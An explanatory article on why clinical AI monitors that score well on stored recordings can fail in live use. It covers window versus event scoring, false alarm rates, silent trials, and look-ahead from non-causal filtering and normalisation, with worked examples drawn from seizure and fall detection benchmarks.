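# Why clinical AI monitors validated on recordings can fail in live use

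## What offline evaluation and live monitoring are

A clinical monitor measures a patient repeatedly and raises an alarm when the measurements suggest that something is wrong. Conventional monitors compare each measurement with a fixed limit, such as a maximum heart rate set by staff. AI monitors use a model trained on past patients' data to recognize patterns associated with problems such as a seizure, a fall, a run of abnormal heartbeats or a cardiac arrest in the coming hours. The alarm depends on the model's output, a number that is usually an estimated probability.

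Developers normally test such a model on stored data, after the events are over and someone has marked where each one began and ended. This is offline evaluation, which many papers call retrospective evaluation. In live monitoring, the data arrive as a stream with no marked events and no known end, and a nurse, a relative or the patient must respond when the alarm sounds. For many monitors, the offline score is the only evidence available. Cheng, Hsu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their warning model in *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission using machine learning*, and *Cardia-AI* states the same about a smartwatch prototype.

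### Waveforms and hospital records

Some monitors read waveforms, which are signals that a sensor samples many times a second. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's. Many watches track the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring changes in the light that comes back. Accelerometers measure movement, so they can help detect falls and convulsions.

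According to *SzCORE* (2024), a framework for testing programs that detect seizures in EEG, hospitals mainly use these programs in epilepsy monitoring units, where patients stay for a few days to several weeks and staff can reach them during a seizure. Home recording costs less per day and can last longer, but no health professional is watching all the time.

Other monitors have no sensor of their own and recompute a risk score from the electronic health record, the database in which a hospital keeps vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and admissions. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration* (Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) describes the simple scores that came first, which give each vital sign points for how far it is from normal and add them up. These scores don't account for whether the patient is getting better or worse, or for how a fast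 heart rate means something different in a patient with a fever. Machine learning models can use both trends and combinations of vital signs, but they still depend on how often vital signs are measured. In one dataset the paper lists, staff on general wards took vital signs three times a day, while monitors in intensive care supplied them every ten minutes.

### From the sensor to the person who responds

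When a patient has a seizure in an epilepsy monitoring unit, electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages, and an amplifier turns them into numbers called samples, perhaps 500 a second for each electrode. A program filters out slow drift and electrical interference, then cuts the signal into windows, short stretches that the model scores one at a time. Windows can overlap heavily. *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (Kueper, Kartik and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system meant to detect a stroke patient's intention to move an arm, so that a robotic support can assist. The tests use a one-second window every 0.05 seconds, so most samples fall into about twenty windows.

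The model scores each window, and the program compares the score with a threshold. A single score above the threshold is weak evidence, because chewing or a loose electrode can briefly resemble a seizure. Most monitors therefore add a rule for when to report a detection. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) requires at least eight of ten consecutive windows to be positive. This rule removes stray false positives but delays the alarm. If the monitor scores one new window each second, the alarm comes at least seven seconds after the first positive window, however good the model is.

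To apply the rule, the program has to store its recent scores. It also has to record whether an alarm is already active, or one seizure will set off a new alarm every second. These stored values are part of the monitor's state, along with whatever the filter and the model carry over from earlier samples. When an alarm sounds at a nursing station or on a phone, somebody has to hear it, decide whether to believe it, and walk to the room.

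*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how hospital record data go through the same stages using different systems. A new laboratory result, or a schedule such as once every 24 hours, triggers a request for a prediction. Software collects the patient's data from the hospital's databases and sends them to a prediction service, which prepares them for the model, runs the model and returns the result. The record system then shows an alert or flags the patient's chart. In this scheme, the live software must collect and prepare data in exactly the same way as the software that produced the data for building the model.

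### The basic measures

Suppose a record-based monitor scores 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom later deteriorate. It flags 100 patients, including 16 of those 20.

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: here 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the monitor leaves alone: here 896 of 980, or 91%.
- Precision, also known as positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right: here 16 of 100, or 16%.
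- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. A model with an AUROC of 0.90 puts nine in ten such pairs in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should deteriorate.

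Precision depends strongly on how rare the condition is. On a ward where only 2 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 86 false flags for one or two correct ones, and its precision would drop below 2%.

AUROC has a different weakness. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how an alarm performs at any particular threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even the women at greatest risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

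They also argue that the threshold should be set on medical grounds, according to how bad a missed case is compared with a needless intervention. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, and a threshold of 5% means accepting up to nineteen. A high AUROC doesn't by itself make a model useful, and Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that good discrimination (the ability to rank patients) and good calibration are enough to show that a model can aid decisions.

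All these measures depend on what counts as a single case. In the example, it was a patient. For a waveform monitor, it may be a window, or it may be an event, which is one clinical occurrence with a start and an end. Specificity is hard to define for events because there is no definite number of seizures that didn't happen during a quiet night. Evaluators therefore often report the false alarm rate, which is the number of alarms that match no real event divided by the monitored time. Three false alarms in two days is a rate of 1.5 per 24 hours.

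### Four settings of evaluation

Two questions sort the settings in which people test or use a monitor.

| Setting | Are the data arriving now? | Does anyone act on the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | No; the whole recording is available | No |
| Replay | No, but the monitor receives stored data in the order and at the times they first became available | No |
| Silent trial | Yes | No; the output stays hidden from those giving care |
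| Live use | Yes | Yes |

In offline evaluation, the evaluator can choose which data to test the model on. Kueper and colleagues' offline test used twelve windows from each arm movement. Six ended between 3 and 0.6 seconds before the movement began, when the person was assumed to be at rest, and six ended within 0.14 seconds after it began. The test contained no window from the half second just before the movement, where the right answer is least clear. In their second test, which they call pseudo-online, they slid the window through the whole 5.2 seconds around each movement, including the ambiguous part. This comes close to replay, but it is still easier than a real stream because every stretch contains a movement and the evaluator knows where it is.

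Replay is an old practice in heart monitoring. *Presenting Signals to the Analyzer*, part of a software guide from PhysioNet, an archive of physiological recordings, explains how to turn stored digital ECGs back into analog signals and feed them into the device under test. According to an earlier version of the guide, the advantage of this method is that it tests the entire system, including the hardware that acquires the signal. The main difficulty is keeping the clocks of the player and the device synchronized so that alarms can be matched to marked events. With hospital records, the main difficulty is knowing when each value reached the database, which may be well after someone took the measurement.

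In a silent trial, the monitor runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see its predictions. Silent trials are also called silent evaluations, shadow trials or shadow evaluations (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*). *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places them between building a model and evaluating it in care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, adds that the system should be frozen so that nobody adjusts the model during the trial.

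Live use begins when the output can change what happens to a patient. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* treats whether people have to respond to a tool as the most important distinction for predicting its success in practice, since their response lets one judge the person and the tool together.

The terms papers use do not reliably show which setting they describe. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports wide variation in terms and no formal guidelines. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, group "offline" with "shadow mode" and contrast both with "live", because the decisions do not affect care in either. "Prospective" can describe a silent trial or live use. *SzCORE* uses "off line" for a workflow in which a program searches a finished EEG recording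 to save the physician reading time. A test on finished recordings is close to that use, and the problem of moving to a live data stream hardly arises.

### Failure to generalise and failure on a stream

Medical models often do worse on new patients than on the patients they learned from. A model developed at a large city hospital may perform worse at a small one where patients are older and have different diseases. Researchers call such differences dataset shift, which *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* defines as systematic differences between datasets that are not due to sampling variability. The usual check is external validation, which tests the model on patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is necessary, but researchers can do it entirely on stored data, in which case it is still an offline evaluation.

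A monitor can also fail on the same kind of patients it did well on in testing. Suppose a hospital tests a model on last month's patients and switches it on this month, on the same ward and with the same staff. The stored records included laboratory results that the laboratory had not yet sent at the moment of prediction. The recordings also had no gaps, but the live network drops out twice a day, and staff now have to respond to alarms at night, which the test did not require. The monitor may therefore miss events that it would have caught in the stored data, or staff may not answer its alarms.

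Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, give a way of separating part of this problem from ordinary change over time. They compare three results for one model: its score on stored data from an earlier year, its score on live data from a later year, and its score on stored data from that same later year, which they extract again once the records are complete. Then

temporal shift = score on earlier stored data − score on later stored data

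infrastructure shift = score on later stored data − score on later live data

and the two add up to the whole gap between the original test and live performance. Temporal shift reflects changes in patients and care. Infrastructure shift reflects changes in how software extracts and processes the data, since the patients and the days are the same on both sides of the subtraction. The method requires that somebody keep the live inputs or scores. It also covers only the accuracy of the scores, so alarms that come too late or that nobody answers do not enter into it.

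In practice the two kinds of failure often occur together. A new hospital has different patients and a different record system, so a poor result there does not by itself show which difference caused it.

### The premises behind the inference

Even if new patients are just like those in the recordings, we need six further assumptions to conclude that a monitor with good scores on the recordings will help them at the bedside or at home.

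1. The test counts what matters. A test may count correctly scored windows, while a nurse is concerned with seizures caught and false alarms per night.
2. The inputs exist at decision time. Look-ahead, the use of data from after the moment of decision, breaks this premise. A filter that smooths each point with the help of later points does so without anyone having intended it.
3. The monitor keeps its state correctly. An offline program usually starts afresh with each recording. A live one has to carry on through lost signals, restarts and a change of patient.
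4. The answer comes in time. What counts here is latency, the delay from the start of the event to a stated later point, which may be the alarm or the arrival of help.
5. People can bear the alarms. The alarm burden includes the time, sleep and attention that alarms cost. Even a true alarm adds to it without benefit if it is not actionable, that is, if it calls for no response.
6. Acting on the alarms helps. Staff may already know what the monitor tells them, or have no treatment that works better for being early. *AI as an intervention* argues for judging clinical AI by patient outcomes for this reason, as one would judge any other intervention.

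Most of these are matters of degree, and the acceptable degree depends on the condition being monitored. A ten-minute delay may be tolerable in a risk score that changes over hours, but it would make a cardiac arrest alarm useless.

The settings differ in which premises they can test. An offline evaluation can test the first premise if it counts events and false alarms over realistic stretches of time. Replay can expose look-ahead and state errors, and it can measure the machine's part of the latency if it runs on the actual equipment. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial adds evidence on whether inputs arrive reliably and whether delay or the number of alerts would make the system impractical. It cannot show how people would cope with the alerts, because nobody receives them. Testing the sixth premise requires live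 use and a comparison group whose carers do not get the alarms, because a patient who recovers after an alarm might have recovered without it.

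## Scoring windows and scoring events

Most tests of waveform monitors measure how well the model classifies windows, which is not enough to work out how many alarms will sound in a day or how many of them will be real.

### A day of ten-second windows

Suppose a seizure detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% on ten-second windows that do not overlap. A day contains 8,640 of them. If the patient has one 60-second seizure, 6 windows contain seizure and 8,634 do not, so on average

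true positives = 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 windows

false positives = 0.01 × 8,634 ≈ 86 windows

precision = 5.7 / (5.7 + 86.3) ≈ 6%

The detector still labels about 99% of windows correctly, but this means little because a detector that never raised an alarm would label 99.9% correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, the same model's precision would be 99%.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, simulated this effect for seizures in newborns. They fixed sensitivity and specificity at 90% and gradually reduced the proportion of the signal containing seizures from half to about one-fiftieth, roughly the proportion in one large neonatal dataset. The number of false positives for each true positive rose from below one to more than five, while the AUROC stayed at 0.9. Papers on neonatal seizure detection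 report AUROC more often than any other measure, and some report only AUROC.

The 86 false windows give a window specificity of 99% regardless of when they occur, but the number of alarms depends on their timing. Suppose the monitor merges alarms that are less than 90 seconds apart. If the false windows occur at random times, about 79 alarms remain. If they occur during two-minute bouts of chewing, the 12 windows in each bout merge into one alarm, and the day has about seven alarms. If one loose electrode causes them all in a row, the monitor sounds a single alarm that lasts 14 minutes.

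Sensitivity can mislead in a similar way, because long seizures contain more windows. Suppose a patient has one ten-minute seizure and five 30-second seizures, for a total of 75 windows. A detector that recognises all of the long seizure and none of the short ones has a window sensitivity of 80%, but it has detected only one of the six seizures.

### Event scoring step by step

Event scoring compares the time intervals that experts marked as seizures with those that the program detected. The program must first turn its window scores into a timeline. *LookAroundNet* (2026), a seizure detector tested under the SzCORE framework, moves its window forward two seconds at a time and averages the predictions that overlap. Each unbroken run of positive output then counts as one detection.

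SzCORE has a standard set of rules for the comparison. Wu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *EEGAgentBench*, spell out the order in which to apply them:

1. Merge neighbouring events in each list if the gap between them is shorter than 90 seconds.
2. Split any event longer than five minutes into consecutive events of at most five minutes.
3. Extend each marked seizure by 30 seconds before its start and 60 seconds after its end.
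4. Count a true positive for every extended seizure that a detection overlaps, however briefly, and a false negative for every one that no detection overlaps.
5. Count a false positive for every detection that overlaps no extended seizure.

The matching is not one to one. A single detection can account for two seizures, and several detections around one seizure add no false positives. Sensitivity and precision follow from the counts as before, and many papers combine them into the F1 score:

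F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

F1 is high only when sensitivity and precision are both high, and it needs no count of true negatives.

The documentation of the scoring software, PyPI's *Library for measuring performance of time series classification*, illustrates the rules with a made-up 66-minute recording.

| Marked seizure (minutes) | Detection (minutes) | Result |
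|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | True positive |
| 30 to 35 | 28 to 32 | True positive |
| 48 to 50 | 50.5 to 51 | True positive, because the tolerance runs to minute 51 |
| None | 60 to 62 | False positive |

Scored by event, the detector has a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 86%. Scored second by second, the same detections cover only 6 of the 11 minutes of seizure, so sensitivity is 55%, and precision is 57%. Both sets of figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the detector. *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, a project page from the Swiss university EPFL, states that the choice of data, cross-validation and metrics can radically change the results for the same algorithm.

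In the example, the third seizure counts as fully detected even though the detection began 30 seconds after the seizure ended. That is reasonable if a physician is searching a finished recording. If someone needs to reach the patient during the seizure, the event score should be accompanied by a separate measurement of delay.

The monitor also needs an equivalent merging rule. If the evaluator merges detections 80 seconds apart but the bedside monitor sounds an alarm for each one, staff will hear more alarms than the evaluator counted.

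### The same fall detectors under two protocols

Published papers differ in patients and models as well as in counting method, so comparing them can't show how much the counting method matters. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, kept the data, the windows and the trained models fixed and changed only the scoring protocol. Their data were 145 real falls by 41 people who wore a movement sensor on the lower back. Real falls are hard to record, and much of the earlier research relies on simulated ones.

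The conventional protocol cuts one window around each known fall and draws other windows from the rest of the recording. In the streaming protocol, the program moves through the whole recording one second at a time with no information about where the fall is. Each moment receives the highest score of any window that covers it, and each stretch above the threshold becomes an episode. Episodes less than 60 seconds apart merge into one alarm. An alarm is correct if it overlaps the period from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

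The comparison covered five classifiers in 20 configurations (four window lengths in each of five cross-validation splits). QUANT had the best average F1 under both protocols, but the top classifier differed between protocols in 6 of the 20 configurations. ExtraTrees and MiniRocket scored almost the same under the conventional protocol (0.683 and 0.682), but MiniRocket was clearly ahead under the streaming protocol (0.739 against 0.668).

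Aderinola and colleagues relate these changes to the collapse ratio, their term for the number of false windows per false alarm. QUANT had a ratio of 1.09, so nearly every false window was a separate alarm. ResNet, a deep neural network, had a ratio of 6.07 because it fired repeatedly during the same stretch of activity, so window scoring counts about six errors for each false alarm a person would receive. Window scores can therefore understate a detector's performance as well as overstate it.

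The effect on rankings may be smaller than six in twenty suggests. On the 21 falls the researchers held out for a final check, MiniRocket came first under both protocols, and no classifier's F1 differed by more than 0.04 between them. Most of the repeated firing had occurred with windows of 30 and 60 seconds, but the final check used each classifier's best window length, which was never more than 10 seconds. A developer who chooses the window length well might therefore pick the same model under either protocol.

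But the conventional protocol cannot give a false alarm rate at all, because a pool of selected windows has no elapsed time to divide by. Streaming gives one for every threshold. These are QUANT's results at four of them:

| Threshold | Falls detected | False alarms per hour | The same rate over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.35 | 8 |
| 0.36 | 84% | 0.68 | 16 |
| 0.19 | 89% | 1.68 | 40 |
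| 0.07 | 94% | 3.41 | 82 |

The default threshold is 0.50. Treating a missed fall as twice as bad as a false alarm lowers the threshold to 0.36, and treating it as ten times as bad lowers it to 0.19. Detecting 94% of falls instead of 74.8% produces nearly ten times as many false alarms.

The daily rates in the last column are extrapolated from 20-minute recordings, each with a fall near its middle. The recordings contain little of a night's sleep or an ordinary afternoon, so the true daily rate could be lower or higher. Falls are also far more common in the recordings than in life. QUANT's precision at the default threshold was 0.865, but the data contained three falls an hour. For someone who falls once a month, a rate of 0.35 false alarms an hour would mean about 250 false alarms per fall and a precision below 1%. The precision of alarms, like that of windows, depends on how common events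 are, so an evaluator who scores events still needs recordings in which they are as rare as they are in life.

### Seizure detectors on continuous recordings

The largest direct comparison of seizure detectors on such recordings is the SzCORE challenge, reported by Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*. The challenge ran 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG that none of the developers had seen. The data came from 65 patients in a Danish epilepsy monitoring unit, and three experts had marked 398 seizures, or about two per day of recording. The organizers scored each algorithm on each patient separately and then averaged the scores across patients.

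The best algorithm had an F1 of 32%. It found 37% of seizures, with a precision of 29% and 1.34 false positives a day. This selection from the results shows how differently the algorithms behaved:

| Algorithm | F1 | Sensitivity | Precision | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer | 32% | 37% | 29% | 1.34 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 30% | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v1 | 24% | 60% | 15% | 13 |
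| SeizFormer | 4% | 77% | 2% | 83 |
| STORM | 2% | 99% | 1% | 290 |

Sz Transformer beats DeepSOZ-HEM by only two points of F1, but it misses almost two thirds of seizures, while DeepSOZ-HEM raises ten times as many false alarms. A unit with staff close by might well prefer DeepSOZ-HEM, but a family at home might not be able to tolerate that many false alarms. F1 gives a missed seizure and a false alarm equal weight, and there is no clinical reason for every user to do the same.

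The averages also hide large differences between patients. For 15 of the 65 patients, all five leading algorithms had an F1 of zero. HySEIZa v1 ranked sixth by F1 but had the best average rank across patients, because it failed completely less often. Short seizures were harder to detect. Seizures detected by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those detected by more than three quarters.

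Nearly all developers had reported much better results on data they chose themselves. ConvNet's F1 fell from a reported 80–90% to 3%, a random forest's from 80% to 5%, and DeepSOZ-HEM's from 68% to 30%. The counting method can't fully explain these drops, because the patients, equipment and recordings also changed. The Danish data include children and people who could move around with portable equipment.

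Some evidence suggests that the choice of recordings affects scores. Dan and colleagues ran the open-source algorithms on other datasets with the same event scoring. An algorithm called eventNet scored 53% on a public dataset of selected recordings and 14% on the Danish data. DynaSD scored 35% on a collection that consists mostly of seizure events and 6% on the Danish data. The algorithms ranked in nearly the same order on a second continuous hospital dataset as on the Danish one (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order), but the correlation was 0.54 on the seizure-rich collection. The patients also differ between these datasets, so this is not a clean experiment like costream. However, the base-rate arithmetic does predict lower scores on continuous recordings like the Danish ones.

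The challenge tested algorithms offline, on finished files that were mostly about an hour long. The algorithms could use any part of a file to judge any other part. They ran on a computing cluster, and no nurse was waiting for the results. A score of 32% is therefore evidence of how well an algorithm finds seizures in new patients' recordings, and live performance could be worse.

### Newer models

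Developers submitted those algorithms by February 2025. The benchmark is still open to new entries, so the ranking can change. Two other benchmarks from 2026 cover newer kinds of model.

*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) tested EEG foundation models, which developers train on large and varied collections of EEG so that one model can serve many tasks. The seizure part covers seven datasets with about 58,000 hours of recording and 9,000 seizures. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The main score is sensitivity averaged over false alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 an hour, on a logarithmic scale. An untrained copy of one model, with random weights, scored 0.44. Most trained models came within about 0.05 of that, and the best two, NeuroLM and REVE, reached 0.55. Adapting the whole model to seizure detection might give better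 results.

Ranking all the models by window AUROC gave a different order from ranking them by events on all seven datasets, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. On one large dataset, NeuroLM ranked first by AUROC, but a model built specifically for seizures ranked above it on events. This agrees with costream and is based on far more data.

The event score in *NeuroAtlas* also has a weakness. It covers 0.1 to 100 false alarms an hour on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 10 to 100 counts for as much as the range from 0.1 to 1. Two thirds of the score therefore comes from rates above one an hour, or 24 a day, and few wards or families would accept many of those rates. Two models with the same score could also differ a lot at one false alarm a day, because the score does not cover rates that low.

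Wu and colleagues tested 29 general-purpose language models as agents on 280 recordings of up to four hours. The models call signal-processing tools, such as one that measures the power in a frequency band, without receiving the waveform itself, and then submit a list of seizure times. Under the SzCORE scoring rules, GPT-5.6-sol had the highest F1, 0.549, and the median was 0.284. GPT-5.6-sol raised a false alarm in 12% of the recordings without seizures and missed every seizure in 49% of the recordings that had them. GLM-5.1 missed every seizure in 29% of the recordings that had them, but raised false alarms in 96% of the seizure-free recordings.

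Comparing 0.549 with the 32% from the Danish challenge does not show that language models are ahead, because Wu and colleagues balanced their test so that half of the recordings contain a seizure. They kept all 140 recordings with seizures and reduced the seizure-free ones from 529 to 140, discarding the easiest first. Having fewer seizure-free recordings raises precision and having harder ones lowers it, so the net effect is unclear, but the result does not estimate performance on a normal day on a ward. The figures will also date quickly because language models are improving fast.

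### A detector that never switches off

Event scoring can also make a useless detector look good. Kljajic and colleagues point out that under an any-overlap rule, a detector that reports a seizure all day long would have perfect event sensitivity and perhaps a single false detection. If the patient has a seizure that day, the one long detection overlaps it and counts as correct, so precision is 100% as well.

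SzCORE's splitting rule penalizes a detector that is always on, because it splits a day-long detection into 288 five-minute detections, nearly all of them false. In the challenge, STORM had a sensitivity of 99%, 290 false positives a day and an F1 of 2%, as one would expect from a detector that is on almost all the time. The costream protocol has no splitting rule, but it places each alarm at the highest-scoring window of its episode, or the earliest one if several tie. A detector with a constant maximum score would therefore have a single alarm at the start of the recording and miss the fall.

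Splitting long seizures can make a useful monitor score poorly. A 30-minute seizure becomes six events, so a monitor that raises a single one-minute alarm at the start scores one true positive and five false negatives, even though the alarm came when it was most useful. An evaluator who cares about summoning help should count that seizure once.

Kljajic and colleagues recommend reporting both duration-based measures and event counts, with the duration-based measures first. One of these is seizure burden, the number of minutes of seizure in each hour, which they would compare hour by hour between the model and the experts. Seizure burden matters to doctors because newborns with a higher burden tend to have worse neurological outcomes. The researchers also want at least one duration-based measure that takes in true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, such as the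 Matthews correlation coefficient, which is high only when both kinds of error are rare.

That order seems backwards for a monitor that is supposed to call somebody, because the person responds to alarms, not to seconds of signal. The paper's argument against relying on event counts alone is still sound, though it rests on how the measures work and not on an experiment, since the simulated data contain no realistic events. Seizure burden can also hide errors. A model that misses five minutes of seizure and reports five false minutes in the same hour gets the burden exactly right. A model that always reports twice the true number of minutes correlates perfectly with the experts, which is why the paper also suggests reporting the difference in minutes.

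### Hours left out of the false alarm rate

An evaluator can improve a false alarm rate by choosing which hours to include. *CG-MambaNet* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to predict seizures up to 30 minutes ahead. On recordings from 22 children and young people, the paper reports 112.4 false windows an hour but 0.32 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day.

The reduction comes from smoothing and merging. The program averages the last 60 seconds of scores, raises an alarm when the average has been above the threshold for 30 seconds, and resets once it has been below for 60 seconds. This is a sensible design for a device, and merging brings the count closer to what a patient would notice. But the paper doesn't report how long the false alarms lasted. The model wrongly flagged about 23% of seizure-free windows, or about 14 minutes in every hour. If smoothing removed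 none of that time, the 0.32 alarms an hour would have lasted about 44 minutes each on average. Smoothing probably removed a good deal of it, but we can't tell how much from the alarm count.

The denominator of the false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues exclude the four hours before and after every seizure. The full dataset has 198 seizures in about 982 hours, or one every five hours on average. If they were evenly spaced, the excluded periods would cover the entire dataset. Some hours remain because seizures cluster, but they are the hours furthest from any seizure. It is also unclear whether the count includes false alarms from the excluded hours. If it does, the published rate is too high for the hours it covers, and if it doesn't, the rate describes only the quietest part of the recordings.

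It makes sense to leave the hours around a seizure out of training, because nobody can say exactly when the brain's activity starts to change beforehand, so the labels are uncertain. A device on a patient can't skip those hours, because it can't tell that a seizure is three hours away and it has to keep running afterwards. They may well be harder than average, as the EEG can stay abnormal for some time after a seizure and staff may be moving the patient. Kueper and colleagues' offline test of arm movements had the same gap on a much smaller scale, because it left out the half second before each movement.

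An evaluator can leave the uncertain hours out of training and still test the finished monitor on all of them. The evaluator should then calculate the false alarm rate over all the monitored time, and report a separate rate for the hours around seizures if the labels there are in doubt. For a patient who has several seizures a day, those hours may be most of the day.

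## Signal processing that uses the future

An evaluator can count alarms over every monitored hour and still publish results that no live monitor could match, because the software that prepared the signal used data from later in the recording. Standard software processes a whole file at once, and several of its functions use later data to compute the value at each moment.

A computation is causal if its output at time t depends only on data up to t. Any other computation has look-ahead. A live monitor can reproduce an output for time t that depends on data up to t + 2 seconds by waiting two seconds, but it cannot reproduce one that depends on the end of the recording.

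### Filters, smoothing and windows

A filter that runs forwards through a signal delays it, and delays some frequencies more than others, which changes the shape of the waves. On a finished recording, a second pass can undo both effects. *Decoding Emotional Experience through Physiological Signal Processing* (2016) describes how the MATLAB function filtfilt does this by filtering the signal, reversing the result and filtering it again, so that the second delay cancels the first. Engineers call this zero-phase filtering. The paper highly recommends it for a robust classifier.

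The second pass starts from the last sample, however, so each output depends on everything that comes later. Take a simple filter whose output is half the current input plus half its own previous output, and give it a signal with a single spike of 8:

| Samples from the spike | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Forward and backward | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

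The forward filter outputs zero until the spike arrives, but forward-backward filtering makes the signal start to rise before the spike. The strong rhythm of a seizure would leak into the signal before it in the same way, so a model tested on the filtered recording would appear to detect seizures early. Filters that remove slow drift use a long stretch of signal to compute each output value, so they can spread the leak over several seconds.

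Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2024) may have found the same effect in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*. They prepared EEG from 40 people in 2,592 ways and trained classifiers to tell which of two stimuli a person had received, or which of two responses the person had made. With some preparations, especially the higher-scoring ones, the classifiers could tell the conditions apart during the baseline period, before there was anything to detect. The researchers say non-causal filters probably contributed, but they did not repeat the analysis with causal filters, and other choices, including removing a straight-line trend, also made the problem more common.

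Centred smoothing replaces each value with the average of its neighbours on both sides. If a monitor produces one score a second, an 11-point centred average uses five seconds of later scores. The streaming test of fall detectors in the previous section also used later data, because some of the windows that set a moment's score end after that moment. A live monitor can reproduce such results by waiting for that data, but the evaluator has to count the wait as part of the alarm's delay.

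Cutting windows around a known onset is a different kind of look-ahead, because it gives the program the time of the event as well as later samples. *ERP-XTTN* (2026), which presents a classifier of brain responses, uses a causal filter so that its results hold when data are processed as they arrive. It still takes each window from the 800 milliseconds after a known event. That is reasonable when the event is an image shown by a computer, which can record the time, but a seizure monitor in live use receives no signal marking when a seizure started.

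### Normalisation

Patients and sensors differ in their usual levels, so developers often put signals on a common scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Whole-recording normalisation uses all N values:

z(t) = (x(t) − m) / s

where m is the mean of x(1) to x(N) and s is their standard deviation. Trailing-window normalisation uses only the latest W values:

z(t) = (x(t) − m(t)) / s(t)

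where m(t) and s(t) are the mean and standard deviation of x(t − W + 1) to x(t).

Suppose a patient's heart rate over eight minutes is as follows:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats per minute | 70 | 72 | 74 | 80 | 120 | 130 | 130 | 124 |

The mean of the whole recording is 100 and the standard deviation is 26.3, so the heart rate of 80 in minute 4 becomes (80 − 100) / 26.3 = −0.76, which looks slow. With a trailing window of four minutes, the mean is 74 and the standard deviation is 3.74, so the same 80 becomes +1.60 and looks fast.

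If the heart rate had instead settled at 74 from minute 5 onwards, the whole-recording value for minute 4 would have been +2.27, but the trailing value would still have been +1.60. With whole-recording normalisation, a low value in minute 4 is therefore a sign that the heart is about to speed up, and a model can learn to use it. The model would score well on stored data but lose this clue in live use.

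The drawback of the trailing window is that a long episode becomes the new baseline. By minute 8 the window contains only fast heart rates, so 124 beats a minute becomes −0.47, slightly below normal. A longer window postpones this, and a developer can avoid it by taking the mean and standard deviation from an earlier calm period or from the patients in the training data. Both alternatives are causal, but they adapt less well if the sensor moves or the patient's normal level changes.

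### Benchmarks normalised in advance

Sometimes the data a developer downloads already contain look-ahead. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, argue that this undermines most research on early classification, which tries to recognise a pattern from its first part so that a device can act before the pattern is complete. Researchers usually test their methods on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series. The examples in a dataset have the same length and start at roughly the same point, and each has been scaled using the mean and standard deviation of the whole example. A program given only the first third of an example therefore receives values that depend on the other two thirds.

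They tested how much the scaling matters on a dataset called GunPoint, which tracks an actor's hand in a video as the actor either aims a gun or points a finger. They added a random constant between −1 and 1 to each test example, which has about the same effect as tilting the camera by 1.9 degrees. This reduced the accuracy of six early-classification algorithms from 87–95% to 59–71%, and the algorithm that had been the most accurate became the least accurate.

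The experiment shows that these algorithms fail when a signal has the wrong offset, as a live signal often will. It does not measure how well they could perform after retraining on causally normalised data. Wu, Der and Keogh warn that developers cannot just add the missing step. But when they normalised the first part of each GunPoint example using only the data in that part, their error rates were better than those in most papers on the subject. They attribute this to the dataset, in which the two actions differ mostly at the beginning, when the actor fumbles for the gun, and the hand is usually at rest in the last second or two.

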